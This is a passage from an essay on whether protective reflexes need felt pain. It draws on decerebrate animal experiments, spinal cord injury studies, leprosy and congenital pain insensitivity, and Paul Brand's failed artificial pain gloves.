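That is a good reason to study the spinal cord as a mechanism, but a weaker reason to believe that the cord feels nothing. Still, nobody has since found a spinal movement that is easier to explain by assuming that the cord feels something.

### Sherrington's spinal animals

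Sherrington kept the idea that reflexes have a purpose but did not take it as evidence of a mind in the spinal cord. He told his audience at Yale in 1904 that reflexes had to be goal-directed and that their purpose was a proper subject for scientific inquiry (Breathnach, 2004, *Charles Scott Sherrington's Integrative Action*).

Sherrington's observations on animals with severed spinal cords show that the mammalian cord serves withdrawal of the leg better than extension. The flexion reflex, which bends the hind leg, appeared almost from the hour of the cut, and many kinds of stimulus at practically any point on the leg could produce it. Straightening the leg by stimulating that same leg was much harder. It took a special stimulus to a particular part of the foot, and worked only after spinal shock, the period after the cut when the cord's reflexes are depressed. To Sherrington, the muscles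 seemed as perfectly coordinated in the flexion reflex as when he bent the same leg by stimulating the cerebral cortex.

When an animal was stimulated strongly for a long time, the spinal reflex spread to more muscles and tended to cross to the other side of the body. It could also continue long after the stimulus had stopped, so its duration is a poor guide to whether the animal is suffering.

Sherrington found that stimulating almost any point on the leg triggers the withdrawal reflex, which is hard to reconcile with the later discovery that each muscle responds to its own patch of skin. The surgery may partly explain the difference. Cutting the spinal cord enlarges these patches, so the reflex in a spinal animal may be cruder than it was when the brain was still connected.

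Dogs with severed spinal cords also scratch, but less effectively than spinal frogs, which get the acid off. The dog's hind foot swings broadly towards the irritated place, but in Sherrington's experience it practically never reached it, so even a well-organised protective movement can fail to remove the irritant.

### How much brain a frog needs to escape

Early reports of what a "brainless" frog could do are hard to compare because experimenters did not always say how much of the brain they had destroyed. Lewes at first wrote only of "decapitated" frogs, but by the 1870s he and others were recording the level of the cut, and they came to agree on most results. The table combines the accounts of Huxley, Lewes and the physiologist William Rutherford, as Klein reports them. In a frog, the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, lies above the medulla, with the optic lobes above it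 and the cerebral hemispheres at the top.

| What the frog has left | What it can still do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord | Wipe off acid, with the other foot if necessary, even from a leg in an unusual position | Breathe on its own; turn over when placed on its back |
| Cord and medulla | Also breathe, turn over, struggle when grasped and push away pincers | Hop or crawl away |
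| Cord, medulla and cerebellum | Also jump | Balance under difficult conditions |
| Everything except the cerebral hemispheres | Also see, swim, swallow and balance | Start moving without a stimulus; feed itself |

Lewes's account of the frog with only a spinal cord and medulla is the most informative about protection. When he touched its eye lightly, the lid closed. After three or four touches, the frog raised a foreleg to push the object away, and after more it turned its head aside. However long he continued, it never moved away, as it could have with the cerebellum in place. The cord and medulla can push an irritant away or withdraw a limb from it, but they cannot move the whole animal out of danger.

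The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs missing only the cerebral hemispheres could still escape in sophisticated ways. When he irritated the hind legs of one such frog, it hopped towards the light of a distant window and went around a barrier in its path. When he moved the barrier to block the new path, it found another. He also described a pithed frog that swam up into an upturned jar, swam back down until it was clear of the rim, and then rose to the surface.

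These frogs would still have died without a keeper, because they swallowed meat placed in their throats but did not feed themselves. Prochazka and colleagues describe Goltz's animals, and those of the French physiologist Pierre Flourens before him, as motionless unless stimulated. Physiologists therefore came to associate voluntary movement with movement that has no obvious trigger. Lewes eventually gave up spontaneity as a test of will, because the frogs failed it, and relied on choice alone.

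### Decerebrate cats that seemed angry or in pain

A spinal cat, whose spinal cord has been cut off from its brain, pulls its leg away from a harmful stimulus. A decerebrate cat, which also has a working medulla and the part of the brainstem above it, may cry out as well. In *A pseudaffective reflex and its spinal path*, Woodworth and Sherrington (1904) called such reactions "pseudaffective", meaning that they look like expressions of emotion but are not.

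Robert Woodworth, an American psychologist who had worked in Sherrington's laboratory, summarised the experiments for a scientific society that year in *Subcortical expressive reflexes and their spinal pathways*. He reported that strong stimuli given to a recently decerebrated cat produced reactions that would express pain, anger or similar emotions in a normal cat. The cat also gave the "ether cry", which physiologists knew from animals under ether. To find the route of the signals, he and Sherrington cut partway through the spinal cord at different places to see which cuts abolished the reactions. The signals ran up the sides of the cord, not the back. Signals from each side of the body travelled in both halves of the cord, but mostly in the opposite half.

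The response therefore depends on a loop that runs from the spinal cord to the brainstem and back. According to the National Academies chapter, the behaviour is much more complex than a withdrawal because the brainstem can activate the face, the voice and the rest of the body at once.

Woodworth concluded that these reactions do not depend on "the organ of consciousness". He assumed, as Huxley had, that this organ is the cerebrum, but the experiments show only that a cat can produce the reactions without its cerebrum. Lewes had removed everything above the medulla in young rabbits, dogs and cats, and they still cried when he pinched their tails. He thought the cries were probably not signs of pain, but he was sure they were signs of some kind of sensibility. He and Woodworth observed much the same thing but started from different ideas about where feeling happens.

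Researchers usually kill decerebrate animals within a few hours or a day after the anaesthetic wears off. That leaves enough time to see whether an animal cries out when pinched, but not to see how it treats a wound.

### Woolf's decerebrate rats

The neurobiologist Clifford Woolf got around this limit by studying rats that lived on after the operation. He described their behaviour in 1984, and *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (Mason and Lavery, 2022) draws on his account at length. The surgery removes the cerebral cortex, the grey matter beneath it, the hippocampus (which is essential for some kinds of memory), the olfactory bulbs and the diencephalon, which contains the thalamus. It may also remove the superior colliculi, two small mounds on top of the midbrain that help an animal turn towards things. The rest of the brainstem, the cerebellum and the spinal cord remain.

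When he pinched or heated these rats, they withdrew the limb, cried out and turned to lick or bite the injured place. Some made complex attempts to escape, or attacked. An observer who did not know about the surgery would probably have said they were in pain.

Once the stimulus stopped, the decerebrate animals behaved less like animals in pain. They immediately went back to grooming or sitting passively, which Woolf called "indifference". They did not keep licking the injury, hold still to protect it, or avoid the person who had hurt them. Decerebrate animals can learn some simple associations, so the lack of avoidance does not mean they are incapable of any learning.

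Yet these animals' flexion reflex stayed more excitable for weeks after an injury, as Woolf (1983) reported in *Evidence for a central component of post-injury pain hypersensitivity*. Most researchers at the time attributed the tenderness around a wound entirely to its nociceptors. Woolf found corresponding changes in the threshold and size of the reflex, and his electrical recordings traced part of the increase to the spinal cord.

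The two results show that some protective behaviours after injury can occur without others. Sensitization of the withdrawal reflex does not need the forebrain, so a decerebrate rat with a burned paw will pull it away from a touch it would have ignored before the burn. But the decerebrate rats did not show sustained licking, resting or guarding. Any protection the sensitized reflex gives is against the next contact, and the rat does not tend the wound.

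The rats' neglect of their wounds is what one would expect if they felt no lasting pain, but it has other possible explanations, because the surgery removed much more than whatever produces feeling. A rat without a hippocampus, thalamus or hypothalamus may be unable to sustain any activity in response to something that has ended. Or a rat might feel a pinch but be unable to organise an hour of nursing the wound.

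If a paw withdraws more readily after injury in an animal without a forebrain, then a lower withdrawal threshold in an intact animal is not enough by itself to show that the animal hurts more. Similarly, a drug can weaken the reflex without relieving any pain. Mason and Lavery cite experiments in which morphine reduced the tail-withdrawal reflex in both decerebrate rats and rats with severed spinal cords.

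Other decerebrate animals also behave in ways that look emotional. Decerebrate chicks give what an observer would call distress calls when they are cold and contentment calls when they are warm, and they peck accurately at grain moved in front of them with tweezers. Decerebrate rats take more sugar solution if they have gone without food. These responses vary with the state of the body, as one would expect of an animal with moods or appetites, although the parts of the brain usually associated with moods are gone.

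### From "it feels nothing" to "it needs no feeling"

Mason and Lavery use these animals in an argument about fish. People who think that fish feel pain often point to the way injured fish behave, and Mason and Lavery want to know which behaviour deserves any weight. They are themselves undecided about fish, and treat them as though they feel pain as a precaution. By sentience they mean the capacity for felt emotion, including pain, and not every kind of awareness. Their reasoning about decerebrate mammals can be set out in four steps:

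1. Decerebrate rats withdraw, cry out, lick the injured place and attack.
2. A mammal cannot feel anything without its cerebrum, and these rats have none.
3. These rats therefore feel nothing.
4. Anything that an animal can do while feeling nothing does not require feeling.

Withdrawing, crying out, licking and attacking therefore do not require feeling. Mason and Lavery add that a sceptic who sees a fish do these things need not conclude that it feels pain.

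The list describes the rats' behaviour accurately as long as "licking" means only brief licking, during the stimulus or just after it. The rats did not lick for long periods, so the argument does not show whether prolonged licking can happen without feeling.

If an animal that cannot feel can make a movement, then that movement does not require feeling, almost by definition. Feeling may still contribute to the movement in an animal that has it, just as a person can blink on purpose as well as by reflex. And because decerebration strengthens the reflexes, an intact rat might need a contribution from its forebrain to respond as vigorously as a decerebrate one.

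How much these findings weaken the case for fish pain depends on how often animals that feel nothing behave like animals in pain. If unfeeling animals cried out at a pinch as reliably as animals in pain, a cry would not change the odds that an animal is in pain. If they cried out only half as often, a cry would double the odds. Behaviour that decerebrate rats perform as readily as intact ones, such as withdrawal, is therefore close to worthless as evidence of pain. Behaviour that they lack, such as sustained care of a wound, keeps some value as evidence, unless the surgery abolished it for reasons unrelated to feeling.

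The whole argument then depends on the claim that a mammal needs its cerebrum to feel. Mason and Lavery acknowledge that this is an assumption and that not everyone accepts it. They defend it as a view held widely and confidently enough that research guidelines already rely on it. The guidelines are evidence that experts believe the assumption, but they do not test it.

Mason and Lavery restrict the assumption to mammals and birds. They reason that an animal that never evolved a cerebrum like ours might feel by other means, while an animal that did evolve one may depend on it. This is consistent with their reply to researchers who argue that fish cannot feel pain because they lack a six-layered cortex. Mason and Lavery ask how anyone can be sure that six layers are essential, and quote a warning against guessing which features consciousness needs. But their position requires that, in mammals,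 the forebrain took over feeling entirely and left none in the brainstem, when it might instead have elaborated something the brainstem already did.

The evidence offered for protective responses without felt pain comes from decerebrate animals, organisms without a nervous system, spinal cords cut off from the brain, and people who are asleep, under anaesthesia or unaware of a stimulus. A single-celled *Paramecium* jerks backwards from an electric shock. The leaves of the sensitive plant, *Mimosa*, close when touched, and spraying them with the local anaesthetic lidocaine weakens their response to a lit match. Withdrawal from harm appears in nearly all of these cases, so the conclusion that it needs no feeling would survive even if decerebrate rats turned out to feel something. The evidence on turning to lick an injury and attacking its source comes almost entirely from decerebrate animals,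 so the conclusion that these responses need no feeling depends on the claim that feeling requires the cerebrum.

### The case for feeling in the brainstem

The neuroscientist Björn Merker argued in 2007 that the upper brainstem, not the cortex, brings together what is around the animal, what it needs and what it should do next. He thought this was enough for a basic form of consciousness, to which the cortex adds detail. Part of his evidence came from rats and cats that lost the cortex early in life and went on to play, mate and look after their young. He also described children with hydranencephaly, in which fluid fills most of the space where the cerebral hemispheres should be. These children can smile, laugh and cry, and some respond differently to familiar people and strangers.

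If Merker is right, a mammal can feel without its cortex, and any argument that assumes otherwise fails. His evidence includes smiles and cries, but James anticipated the objection that such behaviour may not express feeling. Someone who thinks a decerebrate chick's distress call is an empty reflex can say the same of a child's cry. Some children with hydranencephaly also have remnants of cortex, whose contribution is hard to measure. Still, the behaviour of these children and animals is much more varied and sustained than that of Woolf's rats, and they can act without a prompt, which Goltz's frogs could not do.

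Merker's view applies less directly to decerebrate animals than to decorticate ones. His "upper brainstem" includes the midbrain and structures around the thalamus. Decerebration removes or disconnects the structures around the thalamus and, depending on where the surgeon cuts, possibly the superior colliculi, which are central to his account. One could therefore accept his claims about children without a cortex and still doubt that Woolf's rats felt their burns. That doubt should be weaker for a rat that kept its colliculi.

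Laboratory rules distinguish between decerebrate and decorticate animals. Surgeons decerebrate an animal under deep general anaesthesia. Once the anaesthetic wears off, researchers generally regard the animal as free of pain and may operate on it again without anaesthetic. This is much of the value of decerebrate animals to researchers, because anaesthetics change the activity of the nerve cells they want to record. For decorticate animals, the National Academies chapter requires anaesthesia throughout, and it cites Merker for the possibility that the thalamus processes pain.

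That rule is a sensible precaution, because an animal wrongly assumed to feel no pain would suffer, but it does not reflect a finding that decorticate animals feel pain. The same reasoning could extend to decerebrate animals, particularly those that live for weeks, if one gave even modest weight to Merker's argument about the midbrain. Mason and Lavery do not propose this, but they call the responses of decerebrate mammals especially disturbing, since researchers have so often exposed them to things that would hurt an intact animal.

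In most questions about pain, researchers can check an assumption about animals by asking people, but people cannot report what an isolated brainstem or spinal cord feels. A person who lost the whole cerebrum would also lose speech, so nobody can report what a brainstem feels, if anything, when it works alone. A person with a severed spinal cord can report feeling nothing in the foot, but that report comes from the brain, above the cut, so it cannot rule out the isolated consciousness that Lewes imagined in the cord.

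A related difficulty arises in experiments on people who seem unaware of a stimulus. Mason and Lavery note that it can be hard to tell whether the person never experienced it or experienced it and forgot. Researchers cannot ask a rat without a hippocampus which of these happened. If a pinch caused such a rat a second of pain that it then forgot, the rat would cry out, lick the place and go back to grooming.

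## People who cannot feel an injured limb

People can live for decades after a spinal cord injury, which is long enough to show whether a limb that still withdraws but has no feeling stays healthy. In leprosy, diabetes and some rare inherited conditions, the damage signal fails earlier, in the limb's own nerves, so the person loses both the reflex and the pain. Comparing these groups gives some idea of what the reflex and felt pain each contribute to protection, although every group has other problems that also damage tissue.

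### Laser heat on a foot that feels nothing

Franz, Heutehaus and colleagues (2023), in *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes*, tested 15 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 people of similar age and sex without such injuries. The injuries were one to 32 years old and were in the neck or the upper and middle back. Six people had complete injuries, which on the standard clinical scale means that no sensation or voluntary movement remains in the lowest segments of the cord. The other nine had incomplete injuries, and eight of them could still move many of the muscles below the injury.

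Each laser pulse heated a spot of skin 5 millimetres wide for one millisecond. Unlike an electric shock, this heat mainly excites A-delta and C fibres. Each participant received 60 pulses on the sole and 60 on the top of the foot, 6 to 9 seconds apart, and some also received 60 just below the knee. The researchers moved the beam slightly after every pulse to avoid injuring or desensitising one patch of skin. They recorded from the shin muscle that lifts the foot and from the soleus, a calf muscle that points it down. Three seconds after each pulse, a tone prompted the participant to rate the pain from 0 to 100.

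The injured participants' early muscle responses began roughly 190 to 290 ms after the pulse, and their late ones began 1.2 to 1.5 seconds after it. The uninjured controls had no early responses.

| Where the laser struck | Injured: pulses with an early response | Injured: pulses with a late response | Controls: pulses with a late response | Injured: mean pain rating | Controls: mean pain rating |
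|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole | 9.6% | 19.9% | 2.5% | 4.2 | 14.6 |
| Top of the foot | 14.4% | 20.7% | 4.3% | 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Below the knee | 14.3% | 16.2% | 3.1% | 1.7 | 14.4 |

Most pulses produced no late response, even in the injured group. The injured participants responded to an average of 20 per cent of pulses, or 12 out of 60, though a few very reactive people raised that average. The median on the sole was 10 per cent, or six pulses. About three-quarters of the injured participants responded at a given site, compared with just over a quarter of the controls, but a single response in 60 pulses was enough to count as responding.

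Franz and colleagues do not say how many of the responders had complete injuries, but their figures suggest that at least three of the six people with complete injuries responded to heat on the sole. None of the six reported any pain from any pulse. The highest share of responders in the paper, 77 per cent, fits 10 of the 13 people with usable recordings from the sole. The two people without recordings seem to have had incomplete injuries, since their pain ratings for the sole are missing too. If so, all six people with complete injuries were among the 13, and at least three of them must have responded even if all three non-responders had complete injuries.

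This muscle activity does not necessarily mean that the foot moved away. The threshold for counting a response was also low, at two standard deviations above resting activity, whereas Ydrefors and colleagues required twelve. So a spasm in the seconds after a pulse could have counted as a response. But chance spasms would not fall into two clusters, and the clusters fit the speeds of the two kinds of fibre. Franz and colleagues compared responses from different sites on the leg and estimated speeds of 5 to 17 metres per second for the early signal and about 1.3 for the late one. In one woman, the late response to a pulse on the sole came 561 ms later than the late response to a pulse on the skin below the knee, 42 centimetres away, which gives 0.75 metres per second.

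In an uninjured person, the C-fibre signal reaches the spinal cord much too late to start the withdrawal, but in these injured participants it produced a separate second contraction. In a 1948 experiment, touching the skin with the heated shaft of a reflex hammer produced a similar double response after spinal cord injury.

The controls' late responses are harder to explain, because a second is long enough to move on purpose and Franz and colleagues did not systematically ask the controls whether they had. People with complete injuries cannot move their legs on purpose, so their responses do not have this ambiguity. The researchers also chose laser energies that seldom move a healthy leg, so the study shows that an injured cord responds to weaker heat, not that healthy people fail to withdraw from heat. Seven of the injured participants were taking baclofen, a drug that dampens spinal reflexes,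 so their response rates might have been higher without it.

When muscles did respond, the responses were much larger in the injured group. Franz and colleagues reported that they were about 100 times larger, but the averages in their table differ by factors of roughly 10 to 30. By either figure, the spinal cord had lost much of its normal inhibition of reflexes. People with more severe spasticity, the stiffness and spasms that follow damage to the descending pathways, responded to more of the pulses. Participants' ratings of how much the heat hurt did not predict how often they responded.

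Eight of the injured participants also had persistent nerve pain below the level of the injury. Three of the eight had complete injuries, and on the day of the test they rated the worst of their ongoing pain at 5, 7 and 7 out of 10 but every laser pulse at zero. Their ongoing pain did not depend on a noxious stimulus, so it could not warn them about the laser or, presumably, about a hot radiator. It also had no detectable relation to the reflex.

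### Movement after brain death and under anaesthesia

Doctors classify an injury as complete from an examination, so a few nerve fibres may still cross it. Franz and colleagues excluded people whose scans showed a severed cord. After brain death, surviving fibres are no longer a concern, because the whole brain, including the brainstem, has permanently stopped working and cannot receive a signal. The spinal cord can survive while a ventilator keeps oxygen in the blood.

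After brain death, the body's reflexes often return. Fingers twitch and toes curl, and a leg may bend at the hip, knee and ankle when a doctor presses on a toe. Occasionally both arms rise from the bed and cross over the chest, which doctors call the Lazarus sign. Reported frequencies vary widely, partly because they depend on how soon and how carefully doctors look, but the movements are common enough that anyone who diagnoses brain death has to know about them. A relative or nurse may easily mistake them for signs of life. Doctors distinguish these reflexes from signs of brain function by the route the signal must have taken. The leg can bend through the spinal cord alone, but a grimace when someone presses on the bone above the eye requires the brainstem, so it rules out brain death.

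Anaesthetists use the withdrawal response to define their unit of dose for inhaled anaesthetics, the minimum alveolar concentration. This is the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients move when a surgeon cuts the skin. Most patients stop responding to speech at a much lower concentration, so many of those who move are already unconscious. Surgeons rarely see this movement because the anaesthetist normally gives a higher dose, adds opioids or uses a drug that paralyses the muscles.

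An anaesthetised patient's report is weaker evidence than a report from someone with a spinal cord injury, because the patient gives it hours later and may have forgotten the cut. Patients on an operating table or a ventilator also provide little evidence about protection, because staff look after their skin, whereas someone who goes home after a spinal cord injury has to protect the limb every day.

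### What the reflex does for the skin

Pressure injuries are among the most common complications of spinal cord injury. Skin and the tissue beneath it die when body weight cuts off their blood supply for too long, usually over the bones that bear weight in sitting or lying. Bath water, heaters or a hot plate on the lap can cause burns. Joints can also break down over years of unnoticed strain, a condition called a Charcot joint, and after a complete cord injury this can happen in the spine.

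A withdrawal reflex gives little protection against pressure because the pressure of sitting on a cushion is not noxious at first and becomes so only slowly. An uninjured person shifts position many times an hour, mostly without noticing, before the discomfort becomes pain. Someone with a complete spinal cord injury feels no such discomfort and cannot use the leg muscles to shift the pelvis. Rehabilitation therefore teaches people to lift or tilt themselves at regular times and to check their skin with a mirror.

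The reflex ought to do better against a burn, which is closer to what it evolved to handle. A hot pan would probably evoke it more reliably than the laser did, since even the controls found the laser pulses only mildly painful. But the reflex could still come too late. Many of the recorded responses came more than a second after the heat, and something very hot burns the skin sooner than that. It could also fail to lift the foot. In the injured group, the shin muscle and the opposing calf muscle often contracted together, which may only stiffen the ankle, whereas the controls' responses were mostly in the shin muscle alone. Franz and colleagues suggest that, without control from the brain, the patches of skin that drive each muscle have spread and overlapped, much as they do in rats after the spinal cord is cut.

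Even an effective withdrawal reflex moves the limb only once, so a leg that jerks away from a heater can fall back against it, and the person will not know unless they are looking. A strong reflex can also cause harm, because spasms rub the skin against a sheet or wheelchair and can throw the person off balance.

This evidence does not show how many of the wounds happen because the person feels no pain. People with spinal cord injuries are also paralysed, so their muscles waste and leave less padding over the bones. The injury disrupts control of blood flow and sweating, and many people lose bladder control, which keeps the skin damp. Infection then turns small wounds into large ones. These problems would make a pressure injury more likely or worse even in someone who could feel pain.

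Comparing two groups of paralysed people would be more informative. A spinal cord injury at chest level usually spares the reflex circuits for the legs, while damage to the cauda equina, the bundle of nerve roots below the end of the cord, destroys the pathway into and out of them. Both can leave a person without feeling or voluntary movement in the feet, but only the chest-level injury leaves the reflex. If the reflex protects the skin much, people with chest-level injuries should have fewer burns on their feet. The comparison would still be flawed, because muscles with no working nerve supply waste more than muscles that still go into spasm, and so give less padding.

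### When the signal fails in the limb

Paul Brand, a British surgeon, spent most of his career treating people whose hands and feet had gone numb from leprosy. When he began teaching at Vellore in southern India in 1946, doctors generally believed that the disease made fingers and toes rot away, according to the International Leprosy Association's *Dr Paul Wilson Brand*. Brand concluded that infection destroyed the tissue because patients went on using injured hands and feet. Leprosy mainly attacks the nerves, so they could not feel the damage.

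In an article adapted from his memoir, Brand emphasizes wear more than infection and writes that patients often wear their hands and feet down to stumps. The two accounts are compatible if a numb hand gets small wounds, continued use keeps them open, and infection spreads from them into the bone. In either case, the damage should be preventable.

The best support for this in Brand's account comes from treatment. A retired New Zealand surgeon came to Vellore and spent hours adjusting each pair of shoes until the patient's foot showed no more points of stress. A nun healed foot ulcers by building up thin layers of felt around them, fitted to the shape of the foot. If leprosy itself were rotting the flesh, moving the pressure elsewhere should not have helped. These are Brand's recollections, not trials, but they agree with what he taught other doctors. In a training video made for the 1984 International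 Leprosy Congress, he presented the deformities as preventable if staff took the proper steps.

Patients who cannot feel an injured limb can do themselves serious harm without noticing. *The Gift Nobody Wants* (Brand and Yancey, 1993), the memoir Brand wrote with the journalist Philip Yancey, describes a man with leprosy who tucked his crutches under his arm and ran on a dislocated ankle to get near the front of a queue. He arrived smiling. The end of the leg bone had broken through the skin, and Brand found small stones and twigs in the marrow and had to amputate below the knee. The man had working muscles and could have told by looking that the ankle was unfit to run on, but he felt nothing that made running seem like a bad idea at the time.

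Leprosy removes pain unevenly. Jain, Pasricha and Guha used graded stimuli to test the centres of 110 patches of affected skin in 97 patients. Pain was completely gone in 37 patches, normal in 8 and reduced in the rest. Of the 66 patches they tested for touch, 22 had lost it completely. Someone with leprosy may have a numb fingertip beside one that can still hurt, and may not know which is which. The University of Virginia School of Nursing's *Steel wire pressure aesthesiometer* describes an instrument for finding such losses that a researcher at the American leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, patented in 1982. Finding a loss early let staff protect the hand or foot before it was wounded.

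Diabetes also damages nerves, usually starting with the longest ones, so people lose feeling first in their toes and feet. A person may walk all day on a blister or a pebble in the shoe without noticing. Brand moved to Carville in the 1960s and applied the methods he had developed for leprosy to diabetic feet. Banerjee (2006) writes that others extended his work to spinal cord injury. But diabetes also often narrows the arteries of the leg and slows healing, so loss of pain is only part of the reason that a small wound, which would close in a healthy foot, may end in an amputation.

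People born unable to feel pain come closest to a clean test, because most of them have normal muscles and good circulation. Scientific American's *MIND on Pain* reports fewer than 30 people with one such genetic condition and quotes the geneticist Geoffrey Woods, who studied a group of them in northern Pakistan. They are healthy, have normal intelligence, and can sense touch, heat, vibration and the position of their bodies. One of them did not notice a nail in his foot. The children get bruises, cuts and scalds as they explore.

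Woods first heard of these families through a boy who walked on burning coals and stuck knives into himself for street crowds. By the time Woods found the family, the boy had died after jumping off a roof as a stunt. The story comes from a magazine article quoted in Gwern Branwen's online essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. For most children, the memory of earlier falls is a reason not to jump. The boy needed such a reason, and a faster reflex would not have saved him.

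Some inherited conditions that impair pain also have other effects. The Scientist's *Life without Pain* describes a boy with two mutations in the gene NTRK1, which the body needs to build certain nerve cells. He had severe sores in his mouth at four months, lost teeth while gnawing on toys, and bit off part of his tongue almost without complaint. X-rays later showed a skull fracture that nobody had noticed. He also had minor wounds that would not heal, perhaps because he kept reopening them without feeling pain, or because the mutations impaired healing directly.

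The case of Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, makes poor healing a less likely explanation for such injuries. She has mutations that affect the body's own cannabis-like signalling system, and her cuts and burns heal quickly with little scarring. She still burned herself many times, and often noticed only when she smelled her flesh burning. At 65 she had a hip replaced because the joint had degenerated severely without hurting, and afterwards she rated her pain at zero every time but once, when she rated it 1 out of 10. The case reports quoted in Branwen's essay do not establish whether she had a normal withdrawal reflex, but if she did, it did not move her hand soon enough to prevent the burns.

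The limits of withdrawal reflexes are clearest in the joints. The psychologist Ronald Melzack and the physiologist Patrick Wall described a woman they called Miss C., who felt no pain and suffered third-degree burns when she knelt on a hot radiator to look out of a window. She also damaged her knees, hips and spine and needed several operations. Her surgeon attributed the joint damage to her failure to shift her weight when standing, turn over in her sleep or avoid certain postures. Other people do these things without thinking. They also limp after twisting an ankle, which rests the joint, but Miss C. had no pain to make her limp.

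Branwen also mentions the Marsili family in Italy, who have a mutation that partly impairs pain. They feel pain only briefly, and they still break bones and collect scars, though they avoid the worst injuries. This would make sense if pain protects people both by interrupting what they are doing and by making them rest the damaged part, since pain that ends within seconds can interrupt them but hardly makes them rest. One family is a small sample, and the mutation may have other effects.

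Brand's best-known patient, a girl he calls Tanya, is harder to classify. When she burned herself or bit a finger, she felt a tingling that she rather enjoyed. As a toddler she bit off a fingertip and painted with the blood, and she learned that pretending to bite made her parents give in. She stepped on nails and left them in, and when she twisted an ankle she did not limp, so she twisted it again. By 11 she had lost both legs and most of her fingers. Because she felt tingling, her nerves must have carried some signals to her brain. Her condition may have been closer to pain asymbolia, in which people recognise pain but do not mind it, than to that of Woods's patients. She may also have kept some of her reflexes.

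| Condition | Where the damage signal stops | Withdrawal reflex | Can the person move the limb? | Other causes of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete spinal cord injury in the neck or chest region | In the cord, on its way to the brain | Usually present, often exaggerated | No | Immobility, disturbed blood flow, damp skin, infection |
| Leprosy | In the nerves of the limb | Weak or absent where feeling has gone | Usually, though some muscles may be paralysed | Infection, deformity from paralysed muscles |
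| Diabetic neuropathy | In the nerves of the limb, feet first | Weak or absent where feeling has gone | Yes | Narrowed arteries, slow healing, infection |
| Congenital insensitivity to pain | In nociceptors that are missing or do not transmit | Probably weak or absent in most forms | Yes | Poor healing in some forms, no early lessons from pain |

No one in the table has a working reflex and free movement but no pain. People with spinal cord injury keep the reflex but cannot act on any other warning, while people with the nerve diseases and mutations mostly keep that ability but lack the reflex. The injuries of people who feel no pain therefore reflect the loss of the whole protective system and cannot be attributed entirely to the absence of pain's unpleasantness.

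The comparison rules out the idea that people need only information about danger to avoid injury. Miss C. could presumably see the radiator, and Jo Cameron could smell the burn. Woods's patients can feel heat, and they know that fire and knives injure people. Touch, sight and smell either came too late or did not make them stop.

### Brand's artificial warning system

If the missing part is a signal from the skin, a device should be able to supply one. In 1969 a team of engineers described such a device for people with numb hands. Flexible sensors containing a thread of mercury lay against the finger. Pressure changed the mercury's electrical resistance, and an oscillator turned the change into a tone whose pitch depended on the pressure, so the wearer could hear how hard they were gripping.

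Brand's group spent several years on a more ambitious project, which Branwen's essay summarises from the memoir. They tried to make gloves and socks, connected to a computer, that would continuously measure heat and pressure and warn a person with leprosy or diabetes before an injury. The warnings reached the wearers, but the patients ignored them because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on had an immediate benefit, while the injury lay in the future.

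Brand's group then added electric shocks. The shock had to go to skin that could still feel, so it hurt somewhere other than the place in danger. Brand saw patients switch the shocks off before doing something dangerous and back on afterwards. On Branwen's reading of the memoir, the project ultimately failed because of this, not because of any technical problem.

Brand gave a different emphasis in an interview, Christianity Today's *God's Astounding Laws of Nature*. He said that his team abandoned the artificial pain system partly because its metal and electronic components broke down after a few hundred uses, while the body requires millions from each of its pain cells. If every step counts as one use, a person walking at 100 steps a minute would wear out a sensor in the sock in less than ten minutes.

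Both reasons can be true, but they support different conclusions. The memoir's version suggests that a warning has to hurt, and Branwen uses it this way in a longer argument about why pain is unpleasant. The interview suggests that the sensors were nowhere near good enough, which leaves open whether a better sensor would need to hurt.

Brand's account comes from a memoir published seven years after he retired from Carville, and he already believed in the value of pain. He wrote that if he could choose one gift for people with leprosy, it would be pain. He had also looked after these patients for decades and had no obvious motive to invent the failure of his own project. It is reasonable to believe that he saw patients switch off the shocks, but his recollection does not establish how many did so, how often, or whether those who kept the device on had fewer injuries.

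There is also a problem with the inference itself. Unlike the earlier warnings, the shocks were unpleasant, and patients evidently disliked them enough to avoid them. They found it easier to use the switch than to put down whatever they were holding. The experience is therefore evidence that an unpleasant signal fails when the wearer can turn it off. Branwen's essay draws much the same conclusion, that people cannot be trusted with a switch for pain. This conclusion is about control over the signal, so it would apply to a siren as well as to a shock.

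To separate the effects of the signal's painfulness and the wearer's inability to silence it, someone would have to vary the two independently. A neutral signal might still be easy to ignore even if the wearer could not silence it, as the first version was. A painful one that the wearer could not silence might protect very well, although patients might refuse to wear it. A tool that loosens its grip or cuts its power when the pressure gets too high would protect the hand without pain or the patient's cooperation. Brand's padded shoes protect the foot in the same way, by reducing the load on every step.

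People don't always heed natural pain either. Some athletes end their careers by playing on injured joints, and people with toothache take a painkiller and put off the dentist. Brand's patients behaved like other people who have an unpleasant signal and a way to stop it. But their switch worked perfectly every time, while the ordinary ways of relieving pain are slow and incomplete.

The unreliable components may have affected patients' behaviour as well as the glove's durability. Patients whose gloves sometimes gave shocks for no reason, or stopped working without warning, would learn that the signal meant little, and it would be sensible for them to switch the glove off before starting a job. A doctor watching them could not tell whether they did so for this reason or for the one the memoir gives, that they wanted to get on with what they were doing.

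## Experiments that remove the unpleasantness and spare the reflex

None of the patients described so far had a working withdrawal reflex, free use of the limb and no pain at the same time. Researchers have tried to create that combination in rats and mice by destroying or silencing a chosen group of nerve cells in an otherwise intact animal. They then compare the animal's reflexes with its slower behaviour typical of pain, such as licking a sore paw for minutes or avoiding the place where the injury happened.

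If the animal keeps the reflex and loses the slower behaviour, the silenced cells were necessary for the slower behaviour but not for the reflex. The two could still share a single pathway, because licking for a minute may need a stronger signal than one quick movement of the paw, and partial damage to the pathway would then abolish the licking first. Separate circuits become much more likely if another operation abolishes the reflex in an animal that still licks or avoids.

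### The place avoidance test

Licking is only a rough guide to unpleasantness, since decerebrate rats also briefly lick a pinched paw. Many researchers prefer conditioned place avoidance, which measures what an animal does after the stimulus has stopped. A rat first explores an apparatus with two or more compartments that differ in their walls, floor or smell, and the researcher records how long it spends in each. In training, the researcher shuts the rat in one compartment with a noxious stimulus and, at other times, in another compartment without it. The rat then explores freely again. The avoidance score is how many fewer seconds it spends in the compartment paired with the stimulus than it did before training.

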